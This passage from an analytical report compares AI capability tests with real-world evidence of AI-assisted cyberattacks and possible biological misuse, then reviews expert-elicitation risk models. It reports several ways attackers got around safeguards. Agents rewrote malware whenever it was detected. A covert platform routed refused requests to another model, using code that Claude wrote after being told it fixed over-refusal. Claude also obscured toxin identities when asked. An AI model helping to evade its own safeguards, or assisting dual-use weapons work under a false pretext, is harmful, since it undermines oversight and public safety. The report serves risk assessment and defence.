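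Google's analysts found that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the NCSC also calls them noisy and easy to detect. The tests would lead us to expect this weakness, because high scores on ranges without defenders don't show whether a model can avoid detection. GTG-20006 worked on that problem separately by having agents rewrite its programs whenever a security product detected them.

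### Do success rates and losses match?

Investigators occasionally report enough to calculate a rough success rate. GTG-1002 succeeded against "a handful" of about 30 targets, which would be 10% if that means three and 20% if it means six. The Chinese-speaking group got into at least three of the roughly 50 organisations it targeted, or 6%. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports a much higher rate, with four of the first five AI-agent attacks that Switzerland confirmed succeeding, including two on critical infrastructure.

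These rates are not comparable. An organisation may count as a target because someone scanned its website, whereas the Swiss cases include only attacks that investigators noticed, examined and linked to AI. Attacks that fail at once are much less likely to be among them. The two lower rates are close to the 10% that Murray and colleagues assumed for ransomware gangs without real help from AI. Spies choose harder targets than those gangs do, so AI may have raised spies' chances of success considerably, but these rates do not show that it did.

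AI seems to have made the most visible difference in the number of attempts. After finding one method that worked, the actor who wanted the unreleased Claude model tried it on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Mexico Business News reports that Amazon found a Russian-speaking attacker had used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries. The NCSC similarly judges that the frameworks exploit no new weaknesses and do nothing a typical attacker could not already do, but are faster, cheaper and more persistent than people. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

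In the risk chain, these observations are mostly about N and a, while hacking tests mainly measure p. An agent that can work unsupervised allows more attempts, but how many more also depends on how many stolen accounts are available and how many organisations are badly protected, and a benchmark score measures neither.

Nobody has a good count of attempts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Infrawatch found 8,105 internet hosts running hacking frameworks of this kind, but some belong to legitimate testers. If, for illustration, one in ten belonged to an attacker and each of those was used against 20 organisations a month, there would be about 16,000 attempts a month. The success rate p would be 1% if 160 succeeded and 10% if 1,600 did. To tell these cases apart, victims and investigators would have to detect and report most of the intrusions.

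Even a complete count would not show what would have happened without AI. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of each operation, and argues that campaigns like those in its September cases would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is an expert opinion, with no comparison group. ShinyHunters was carrying out large data thefts before this report, and if GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard, it belongs to a state service that has been breaking into foreign governments for many years. Much of the harm in those two cases might have happened without Claude. The activist and the students are better candidates for large uplift, although nobody has published what they could do before they had a model.

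Official UK figures do not show whether attacks rose or fell while AI-assisted attacks were supposed to be increasing. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* gives the NCSC's count for the year to August 2025 as 204 nationally significant attacks, up from 89. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80 for the following year. The agency presumably now counts differently, because its head said earlier in 2026 that the rate had held fairly steady at four a week, or about 200 a year, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The later count also ends on 31 August, just before the marked rise that the NCSC reported.

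Google's figures moved in the expected direction. Help Net Security reports that both published software flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, reached 22 in August, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. If such exploits appeared independently at a steady rate of 8 a month, a month with 22 would be a roughly one-in-30,000 event, so something had probably changed. The cause may not have been attackers' use of AI, since defenders also use models to find flaws and investigators may have become better at noticing attacks. Part of the increase in published exploits may also come from exploits that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a web programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online.

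The clearest new figures on losses concern stolen access to AI models. Google's incident responders dealt with several cases in which criminals broke into a company's cloud account and ran AI models at its expense, sometimes adding more than $100,000 in charges in a day and up to $1 million in total. These losses show that criminals value access to models, but they did not come from better hacking, and a hacking score would not have predicted them. For ordinary intrusions, NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If so, the number of attacks may grow while the harm from each stays much the same, and annual loss totals would be slow to show the change.

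Decoys could supply some of the missing data. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC recommends using false credentials that no legitimate user would touch as an early warning of attacks by agents. A fixed set of decoy systems on the internet would log failed attempts as well as successful ones, so researchers could see whether the number of attempts jumps after a new open model or framework appears. However, decoys imitate easy targets, so they would be of little use for estimating how often an agent gets into a well-defended company.

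## Reports of possible biological misuse of AI

There is much less real-world evidence for checking AI test scores in biology than in cybersecurity. The public evidence consists mainly of one company's account of suspicious research, press reports of people asking chatbots about weapons, a few criminal cases, and a speech by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. None of these describes an attempt to cause an epidemic with the help of AI.

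### Five cases at Anthropic

The September 2026 report in which Anthropic described GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters thefts also presents five cases of scientists who used Claude for dual-use research while hiding where they were or what the work was for. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons.

| Case | What the user wanted | What happened |
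|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous | A filter blocked the request |
| 2 | Help over several weeks with planning experiments on a virus that might cause a pandemic | Filters blocked the stronger models, so the user relied on the weakest ones |
| 3 | A grant application for virus research at a state-linked laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
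| 4 | A catalogue of natural toxins and software for designing new ones, with medical aims | Claude helped, mostly without obstruction |
| 5 | Redesigned toxins for a national research programme, and progress reports on the work | Claude helped, and kept the toxins' identities vague when told to |

Case 1 shows how hard it is to stop this kind of use. The application seemed to come from civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform sent its traffic through servers in the United States, used a service that stores no data, and passed requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code, which the developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the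 accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same virus project, and Anthropic infers from this that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

Anthropic claims that scientists linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely get around its controls to use Claude for it. It does not assert that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm, or present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

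Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic does not say how many. The figure of 35 cannot be used for N, the number of threat actors, because it includes many scientists who are no threat and probably misses others who hid their employer well. It also counts research projects, and even a worrying project is not an attempted attack.

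### Why intent is so hard to see

Among users in the countries concerned, a hidden location is almost no evidence of hostile intent. Anthropic doesn't offer its service there, so nearly every user has to hide their location, including a scientist who wants Claude's help with a cancer drug.

The vague progress reports in case 5 are more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 such projects serves a weapons programme, that 90% of those would ask for vague wording, and that 10% of ordinary projects would too, perhaps to protect unpublished results. The request for vagueness would then raise the chance of a weapons purpose from 0.1% to about 0.9%. The possible harm is so large that this may justify closing an account, but it is a poor basis for counting threat actors.

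Even a scientist's honest explanation might not establish what the work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation described earlier, where most researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A model's user could be equally unaware of a programme's purpose.

Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, because skilled ones disguise their purpose. This is plausible, but it makes the threat from skilled users hard to test, since we would expect innocent-looking conversations from both a weapons scientist and a vaccine researcher. To tell them apart, Anthropic has to rely on context such as the institution behind the work, which the user may be hiding.

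### What an intrusion provides that these cases lack

The victim of a computer break-in has its own records. In the Mexican case, Gambit Security's evidence and Anthropic's supported each other. The biological cases have no victim and no completed act. The evidence comes from Anthropic's records, and outsiders can't easily check it because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly to protect the scientists.

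Anthropic also cannot see the outcome of an experiment, only the conversation about it. If it blocks a request or bans an account, as it should when the work is dangerous, it also stops seeing what happens next. In case 1, any help the scientists got after a refusal came from another company's model.

The company acknowledges a similar limit on its evaluations, writing that they provide evidence of capability but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use the capability to develop biological weapons. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions, but cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

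The cases provide a partial check on written tasks. In case 3, Opus 5 produced the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan, so the ability to write about biology that it showed in tests carried over to a scientist's actual paperwork. This evidence covers only the planning stage, which the tests already covered best.

In Case 2, the scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models had provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It says this is consistent with what it knew of those models, which cannot do expert-level research. This is not an independent check on its assessment of the models, because Anthropic made both judgements and knew the models' abilities when it assessed the conversations. A proper check would require knowing whether the experiments worked and how they would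 have gone without Claude. Anthropic believes the project was at a very early stage.

### Different people from those in the trials

All five cases involve working scientists, several of them at state-linked institutions with laboratories. Many tests and thresholds concern novices, such as the volunteers in the Massachusetts laboratory trial, so the field evidence and the tests may be about different threats. Novice trials do not measure how much a model helps these scientists, and the week one scientist saved on a grant application is not evidence that a beginner could make a virus.

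Anthropic's filter reflects the same division. The company designed it to keep novices from information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it did little to obstruct the work on new toxins in cases 4 and 5. Anthropic now thinks a filter alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones in such technical fields, and it wants to limit its most advanced biological capabilities to users it has verified.

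The five cases include no novices, but this does not show that novices pose no danger. Anthropic chose the cases, and it has a reason to look closely at scientists who evade its regional restrictions. An amateur in a country where Claude is available would not draw attention for that reason.

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, published in July 2026, which found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI said that most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers deadly accurate. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology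 students could follow. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that users sent similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

These findings show that people ask such questions and that models sometimes answer them. But a specialist who judges an answer accurate is doing much the same thing as a grader in a written trial. Given the results of the Massachusetts trial, accurate written answers are weak evidence that the user could have done the laboratory work.

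Nobody seems to know what the users wanted, either. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *WSJ* that people familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether users were trying to make weapons or just testing the chatbots. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police. It says it notifies them when it sees an imminent and credible risk, and no federal law requires more. This policy may protect the privacy of many curious people, but it also means that nobody with search powers checked whether any of these users had bought materials.

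### Criminal cases

Criminal investigations can uncover evidence that an AI company cannot, such as purchases, notes and failed experiments. After a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in California in 2025, the FBI obtained records from an AI chat application that the main suspect had used to research explosives. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that this was the second such case that year. The attack was conventional, not biological, but it shows the kind of evidence a completed act leaves behind. The records do not show whether the bomber could have carried out the attack without AI.

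The closest biological case found in public reports is from India. According to Inc., an American business magazine, Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 who was allegedly planning to attack crowded areas of major cities with a toxin. Inc. cites a report in *The Indian Express* that officials had recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. This is a second-hand account of an allegation, and a doctor may already have known a lot about toxins. The case is some evidence that people with violent plans consult chatbots, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot helped.

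Police in North Carolina arrested a woman in 2025 on suspicion of trying to poison her husband. The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs* reports that, according to an officer's affidavit, she had used ChatGPT to look up lethal drug combinations and several poisons. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, and that the husband has since sued OpenAI. No court has established that a crime took place.

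A third case may have nothing to do with AI. In October 2026 a federal grand jury indicted an Ohio man with a terrorism conviction on charges related to biological weapons and possession of a toxin. WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) mentions no use of a chatbot. Cases like this occurred long before chatbots existed, so a rise in them would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

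All three cases concern toxins, which harm the people exposed to them but do not spread from person to person. Like the small attacks in the historical record, they provide little evidence about the chance of an epidemic.

### MI5's assessment

Intelligence agencies have sources that companies and journalists lack. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said AI was "already supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. He also said his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

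On biology, by contrast, LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that AI's potential to change the threat from biological weapons was "not yet realised", although it was the kind of misuse he gave the most weight. Answering questions afterwards, he said he was partly concerned that people of fairly low sophistication might gain dangerous knowledge if safeguards failed. He said this risk was also "not yet manifest". He named as a separate risk that AI might be used to create entirely new pathogens.

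McCallum's statement is better evidence than the absence of news reports, because MI5 investigates plots that never become public. But it covers only what MI5 knows, and MI5 did not publish the intelligence behind it. The unsophisticated attackers he emphasized are more like the participants in the novice trials than the people in Anthropic's five cases.

MI5 has also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which combines intelligence with technical expertise from other bodies, including the AI Security Institute. McCallum said that its assessments "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). The centre may be able to connect test results with intelligence about real plots, which no company can do alone, but much of its work will presumably stay secret.

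Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is also no public evidence of an AI agent acting by itself to start a biological weapons project, obtain materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous organism or release one. In cybersecurity, by contrast, agents have broken into real organisations' systems without anyone asking them to.

### What a quiet decade would show

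It is tempting to treat the absence of attacks as a test that the models have passed. As an earlier example showed, though, a quiet decade hardly separates a low yearly rate from a much higher one. Two yearly probabilities of an epidemic-causing attack from expert risk modelling, 0.15% and 1.0%, show how little it should change an estimate. The chance of ten years without such an attack is

(1 − 0.0015)¹⁰ ≈ 98.5% at the lower rate

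(1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% at the higher rate

The ratio of the two chances is 0.918, so ten quiet years would cut the odds on the higher rate by only about 8%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would then give the higher one a 48% chance, and their average estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 0.575% to 0.557%. It would take about 80 quiet years to halve the odds.

An attack would change the estimate far more. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is 1.5% at the lower rate and 9.6% at the higher one, so an attack would multiply the odds on the higher rate by about 6.4 and raise the same person's probability for it from 50% to 87%. Strong evidence about the rate would therefore probably arrive only after an attack.

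Quiet years count against very high estimates, but the calculation assumes a constant rate, and AI models improve within months. Years when people had only weak models provide little evidence about the latest ones, and a single quiet year would lower the odds that the 1.0% figure is right by less than 1%.

A lack of reported AI-assisted biological attacks could mean that few people are able to attack, that few are willing, or that safeguards have stopped people whom models would have helped. If safeguards are the reason, the risk could rise sharply once anyone can download a capable model and remove its safeguards.

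Counting attempts would give an answer sooner. Righetti's estimates imply that two or three people a year worldwide would try to carry out a biological attack. If AI doubled that number, a complete count over five years would show about 25 attempts instead of 12 or 13, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Nobody has a complete count, though. Police and intelligence agencies are better placed than AI companies to find secret attempts, but only if someone reports suspicious users to them.

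## Risk models that combine test scores with expert estimates

Nobody has a full count of attempted biological attacks or knows how many cyber intrusions would have happened without AI. Researchers who quantify the risk therefore fill the gaps with specialists' judgement, a practice called expert elicitation. In 2025 Murray and colleagues published a model of this kind for cyber attacks, and Righetti published one for biological attacks by individuals. Both models split an attack into factors, estimate each factor with and without capable AI, and multiply the estimates.

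### From benchmark tasks to yearly losses

Murray and colleagues built scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine. The simplest is an amateur who uses phishing to divert a company's invoice payments, and the most sophisticated is a state service that steals designs from a weapons manufacturer. The others are data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen logins to other criminals, flooding a company's systems with traffic until they fail, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. They left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine don't represent cyber crime as a whole.

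For each scenario, the team picked the necessary steps from the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods, and assumed that an attacker either passes or fails each one. Baseline figures came from security companies, government agencies and news reports, and mostly covered years when attackers made little use of AI. One specialist checked each scenario. The team found very little data on how often a given step fails, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet.

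Next, the team ranked the tasks in each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty and chose some as reference points. Experts then answered questions such as how many ransomware gangs there would be if gangs had unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve a given reference task and every easier one. They answered the same question about attempts per gang, most steps of the attack, and the damage.

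The team used rough arithmetic to place a real AI system on this scale. The best published BountyBench result at the time was five solved tasks out of 47, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the fifteenth would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. The ranking was also uncertain because BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty. The team had an AI model produce the ranking, and a specialist checked part of it.

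The team used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. It invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. For example, with invented figures, an expert might estimate 18 gangs, with a range of 8 to 60 and 80% confidence in that range. One scenario had ten factors with five benchmark tasks for each, so it required 50 such answers from each expert, in two rounds. The nine experts therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms.

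For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of expected yearly losses. Taking every factor from the same expert matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them, and that expert's draws produce some very high loss estimates.

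### Seven scenarios out of nine

The lower of the model's two levels of AI ability matched the best systems of late 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles they attempted and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. At that level, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

The largest relative increase at the 2025 level was in amateur phishing. Otherwise, the results did not consistently show AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage each mattered most in some scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. The simulated experts argued that more attacks would expose a gang to the police and require more infrastructure. Investigators in the field, however, have reported that AI's most visible effect has been on the number of attempts.

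The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a state service. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of 2025 would hinder attackers this skilled. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Some baseline ranges had a long tail of high values, which raises the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where they expected little change. The count of seven out of nine therefore partly reflects how an AI model estimates a range.

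Human and simulated experts both estimated the risk of ransomware against small firms, so their estimates could be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities of success were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which makes no sense if the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can.

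If the humans were right, the model understates the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios, but no data exist to show whether they were. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities. They published the figures partly so that other specialists could say exactly where they disagree.

### What the human experts disagreed about

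The nine human experts disagreed widely about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage, and the record of their discussion shows why. They disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder.

Experts disagreed about the number of gangs. Some argued that the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business is not technical, since LockBit, a large ransomware operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a known gang. Others expected newcomers to work independently, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. Experts also disagreed about how often gangs would attempt attacks. Some argued that AI could increase attempts by doing much of the work of finding flaws and writing exploits, which takes up most of a gang's time. Others doubted that gangs would want to attack so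 often, since this would attract attention.

The experts also disagreed about whether AI would lead to larger ransoms. Several thought it would not, because a company pays what it can afford regardless of the hacker's skill. Others thought AI might find more damaging data to threaten the victim with, or negotiate better in a foreign language. Many found it hard to infer negotiating skill from a hacking benchmark.

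Most of these disagreements are about how criminals, victims and police behave, so neither a higher score on Cybench nor a more realistic cyber range would settle them.

The experts' closer agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The baseline chance of success in this scenario is about 10%, so even a perfect AI system could raise it at most tenfold. Experts could therefore agree fairly well on the probability without knowing much about what a benchmark score implies.

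Some answers suggest the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Each of the nine experts on the panel supplies a ninth of the simulated results.

### Six factors for a lone attacker

Righetti modelled a much narrower threat. His attacker is one person, or a group of up to five, who acts without direction from a terrorist organisation or state and tries to cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He chose these attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI could make the most difference to them. He left out state programmes, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and weapons that do not spread from person to person. His totals are therefore closer to a minimum for all biological risk than to an estimate of it.

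His formula multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money, L the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. R is the share who would try in a given year, E the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D the number of deaths if it does. In the risk chain, A and R together give the number of attempts. L, O and E together make up p, and D is H.

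Righetti's model compares today with a hypothetical scenario defined by two test results. In the first, science graduates' laboratory success rises by 10 points, which he uses as a warning threshold. In the second, graduates using AI write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 on that scale in an earlier RAND study. Righetti does not use benchmark scores.

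The table gives his central values, and an arrow marks each value that changes in the AI scenario. E is 20% and D is 2.5 million in both cases.

| Factor | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| O, would overcome other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
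| R, would try in a year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |

These values come from the chapter in which Righetti derives each factor. His summary table rounds some of them differently, and multiplying its entries gives about 152,000 people able to carry out the work today, not the 89,000 he reports. The table also labels O as the share who would be caught or stopped, although the numbers are success rates.

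With the values above, the yearly chance of a successful release today is

- biologists: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.3 per million = 0.59%
- graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03 per million = 0.16%
- everyone else: 200 million × 0.0005 × 0.26 × 0.01 per million = 0.03%

The sum is about 0.77%, and a fifth of that is a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year, matching the published figure. In the AI scenario, the three groups contribute 1.17%, 3.43% and 1.04%, which raises the annual chance to 1.13%. Righetti reports 1.05% because he simulated the whole range of each factor instead of multiplying central values. His 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% today and 0.15% to 13% with AI.

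In this calculation, biologists account for about three quarters of today's risk, although there are far fewer of them than graduates. In the AI scenario, graduates account for about three fifths of the risk.

He reports 2,000 deaths a year today (146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with AI (1,200 to 305,000). Multiplying the central values of his inputs gives about twice as many. The reported figures are medians, while his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is close to the mean of a skewed range from 0.1 million to 10 million, whose median would be nearer one million. This matters because expected harm is a mean. If the simulated death tolls are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, or some 8,000 deaths a year today and 58,000 with AI.

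Righetti also converts the increase of 12,000 deaths into money. At $8.75 million per life, a value used by the US disaster agency FEMA, the increase comes to about $100 billion a year, which is the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

### The forecasting survey behind the biological figures

Righetti drew on a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute for several factors. In it, 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters answered questions about laboratory success, persistence, willingness to attack and the size of an epidemic. This survey was separate from the one about the Massachusetts laboratory trial.

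The answers on laboratory success ranged over several orders of magnitude. Combining the median answers on success and persistence gives about 11% for biologists and 1% for graduates. Righetti used 1% for graduates but 20% for biologists, partly because an earlier expert assessment had estimated 55% to 75% for highly skilled people.

He gave the survey less weight on other questions. When asked whether a known virus could cause an epidemic if released, respondents split between high and low probabilities, so the median matched almost nobody's view. Some respondents had also misunderstood the question. He relied mainly on private conversations with specialists and estimated a 40% chance that a suitable known design exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounded up to about 20%.

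Estimates of deaths per epidemic differ, even though natural epidemics provide data. Most averages from historical studies and the survey lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. They fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if events that kill more than 100 million people are left out. Subject experts thought an attack was much less likely to cause an epidemic that large than the historical pattern implies.

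Six subject experts and five superforecasters later reviewed the whole model and gave their own estimates.

| | Chance of an epidemic per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Author, today | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Reviewers, today | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Author, with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers, with AI | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

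The reviewers thought AI would multiply the chance of an epidemic by about six, and Righetti's estimate was seven. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers were assessing his report and may have adjusted their numbers towards his. Murray and colleagues warn of the same problem, known as anchoring, in their own expert reviews.

### How much depends on intent

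The trial that defines the AI scenario would measure one of the model's inputs, the graduates' laboratory success. Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much of the increase comes from the others.

| Change, added to those above it | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None (today) | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
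| Everyone else's success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Twice as many graduates and others try | 1.13% |

The trial result alone would triple the risk. Righetti then assumes that an AI system this good would also help biologists and people without a science degree, and that some people would be more willing to try if they knew their chances had improved. The last assumption raises the risk from 0.68% to 1.13%, nearly half of the total increase. It would add much less if applied first, because the doubling it introduces multiplies the number of able people already in the model.

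No capability test can show whether twice as many graduates and others would try, and the true increase could be zero or much larger. If ten times as many tried, the chance of an epidemic would be 4.7% a year.

The planning test, by contrast, does not change any number in the calculation. A good plan should raise O, the chance of overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory. But AI's help in the laboratory would weaken the selection effect described earlier, which should lower O. Righetti assumes the two effects cancel. That may be reasonable, but it means a model scoring 7 out of 9 on attack plans would produce the same estimate as one scoring 3.5 unless someone replaced the assumption.

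Intent also accounts for most of the uncertainty about today's risk. Righetti used comparisons to set R at 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. He found about two people in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they had been able to make one, which he converted to 0.01 per million science graduates a year. Publicly known plots against American presidents come to about 0.1 per million people a year. Survey answers for graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, but he suspected some respondents had misread the question.

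If every group's R moves from the bottom of its range to the top and nothing else changes, the chance of an epidemic today rises from about 0.02% to 1.6%. The published range, which allows for uncertainty in all the factors, is 0.02% to 1.4%. Moving all three groups together slightly exaggerates the effect, but R clearly has the largest influence on the result. The graduates' unaided success rate matters far less. Varying it across Righetti's range of 0.1% to 4%, and adding ten percentage points for AI, changes the result of the AI scenario only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

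Better records could narrow the range for R, but public records may be badly incomplete. For ricin, a poison made from a plant, Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. Intent can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and about half of the attackers were inspired by a group they had no connection to.

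### Comparing the two models

The range of a cyber estimate is harder to read than that of a biological one, because Murray and colleagues chart the middle half of their simulated results, while Righetti gives 90% ranges. A rough conversion is possible for ransomware against small firms. When the simulation uses the human experts' estimates, the mean lies above the middle half, so it is higher than at least three quarters of the results. If the results were lognormally distributed, their standard deviation would have to be at least 0.59 in log10 units, and the top of the 90% range would be at least 85 times the bottom. The real distribution is not exactly lognormal, so these figures are approximate.

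| | Cyber model | Biological model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the baseline | Reports of real attacks, checked by one specialist per scenario | Population data and natural epidemics for A and D, with surveys, interviews and comparisons for the rest |
| Link from test to success | Experts judge what a solved benchmark task implies | A laboratory trial would measure it for graduates, with judgement for everyone else |
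| 90% range of expected yearly harm with AI | Probably 85-fold or more, for one scenario | About 250-fold |
| Means of correction | Yearly records of attacks and losses | New trials for laboratory success, very little for intent |

The cyber range is narrower by a factor of about three at most, and it is still more than twice as wide as the 36-fold range in the earlier invented example. It also comes from the scenario with some of the best records. Estimates for sabotage of an electricity network would presumably be less certain because few cases exist, although the simulated experts' narrow ranges may understate that uncertainty.

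Baseline estimates are therefore better founded for cyber risk than for biological risk. Murray and colleagues could start from known gangs and recorded payments, whereas nobody has observed the kind of attack that Righetti modelled. But a developer needs to know how AI changes these figures. Past records do not contain that information, as the nine cyber experts' disagreement about quantities shows.

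The biological model could turn out to be stronger than the cyber model at linking test results to an attacker's success. A trial in which graduates try to make a harmless virus measures something close to L directly. For cyber risk, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to any factor in their model. They would prefer trials that compare attack success with and without AI, but consider them expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a top state service attacking a weapons manufacturer. The biological model's advantage depends on someone repeating the virus trial with current AI models, and it covers only one factor.

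Both risk models also assume that attackers can use the AI system without restrictions. Righetti estimates the risk before any safeguards so that a developer can judge the value of adding them. Murray and colleagues left out the chance that safeguards stop attackers, because attackers were still getting around them in 2025. They also left out improvements in defence. Either estimate could therefore be much too high for an AI system with restricted access.

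New figures for cyberattacks and losses appear every year, which should make a wrong estimate easier to correct than in biology, but the official figures do not match the scenarios. No agency separately counts the ransomware attacks that the human experts assessed, in which a gang both steals and encrypts a small firm's data. Criminals also change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a gang that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files and now increasingly only steals them. If attacks that combine theft and encryption became rarer, the estimate could look too high even though AI had helped the gangs as much as the experts expected.

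In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they designed the approach to cover biological weapons too, but they have tested it extensively only on cyber attacks. Applying it to biology would replace some of one author's judgements with a panel's and show more clearly where specialists disagree. The panel would still have to estimate how many people would attempt a biological attack, with no yearly figures to check its estimate against.

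## Judgements by developers and governments

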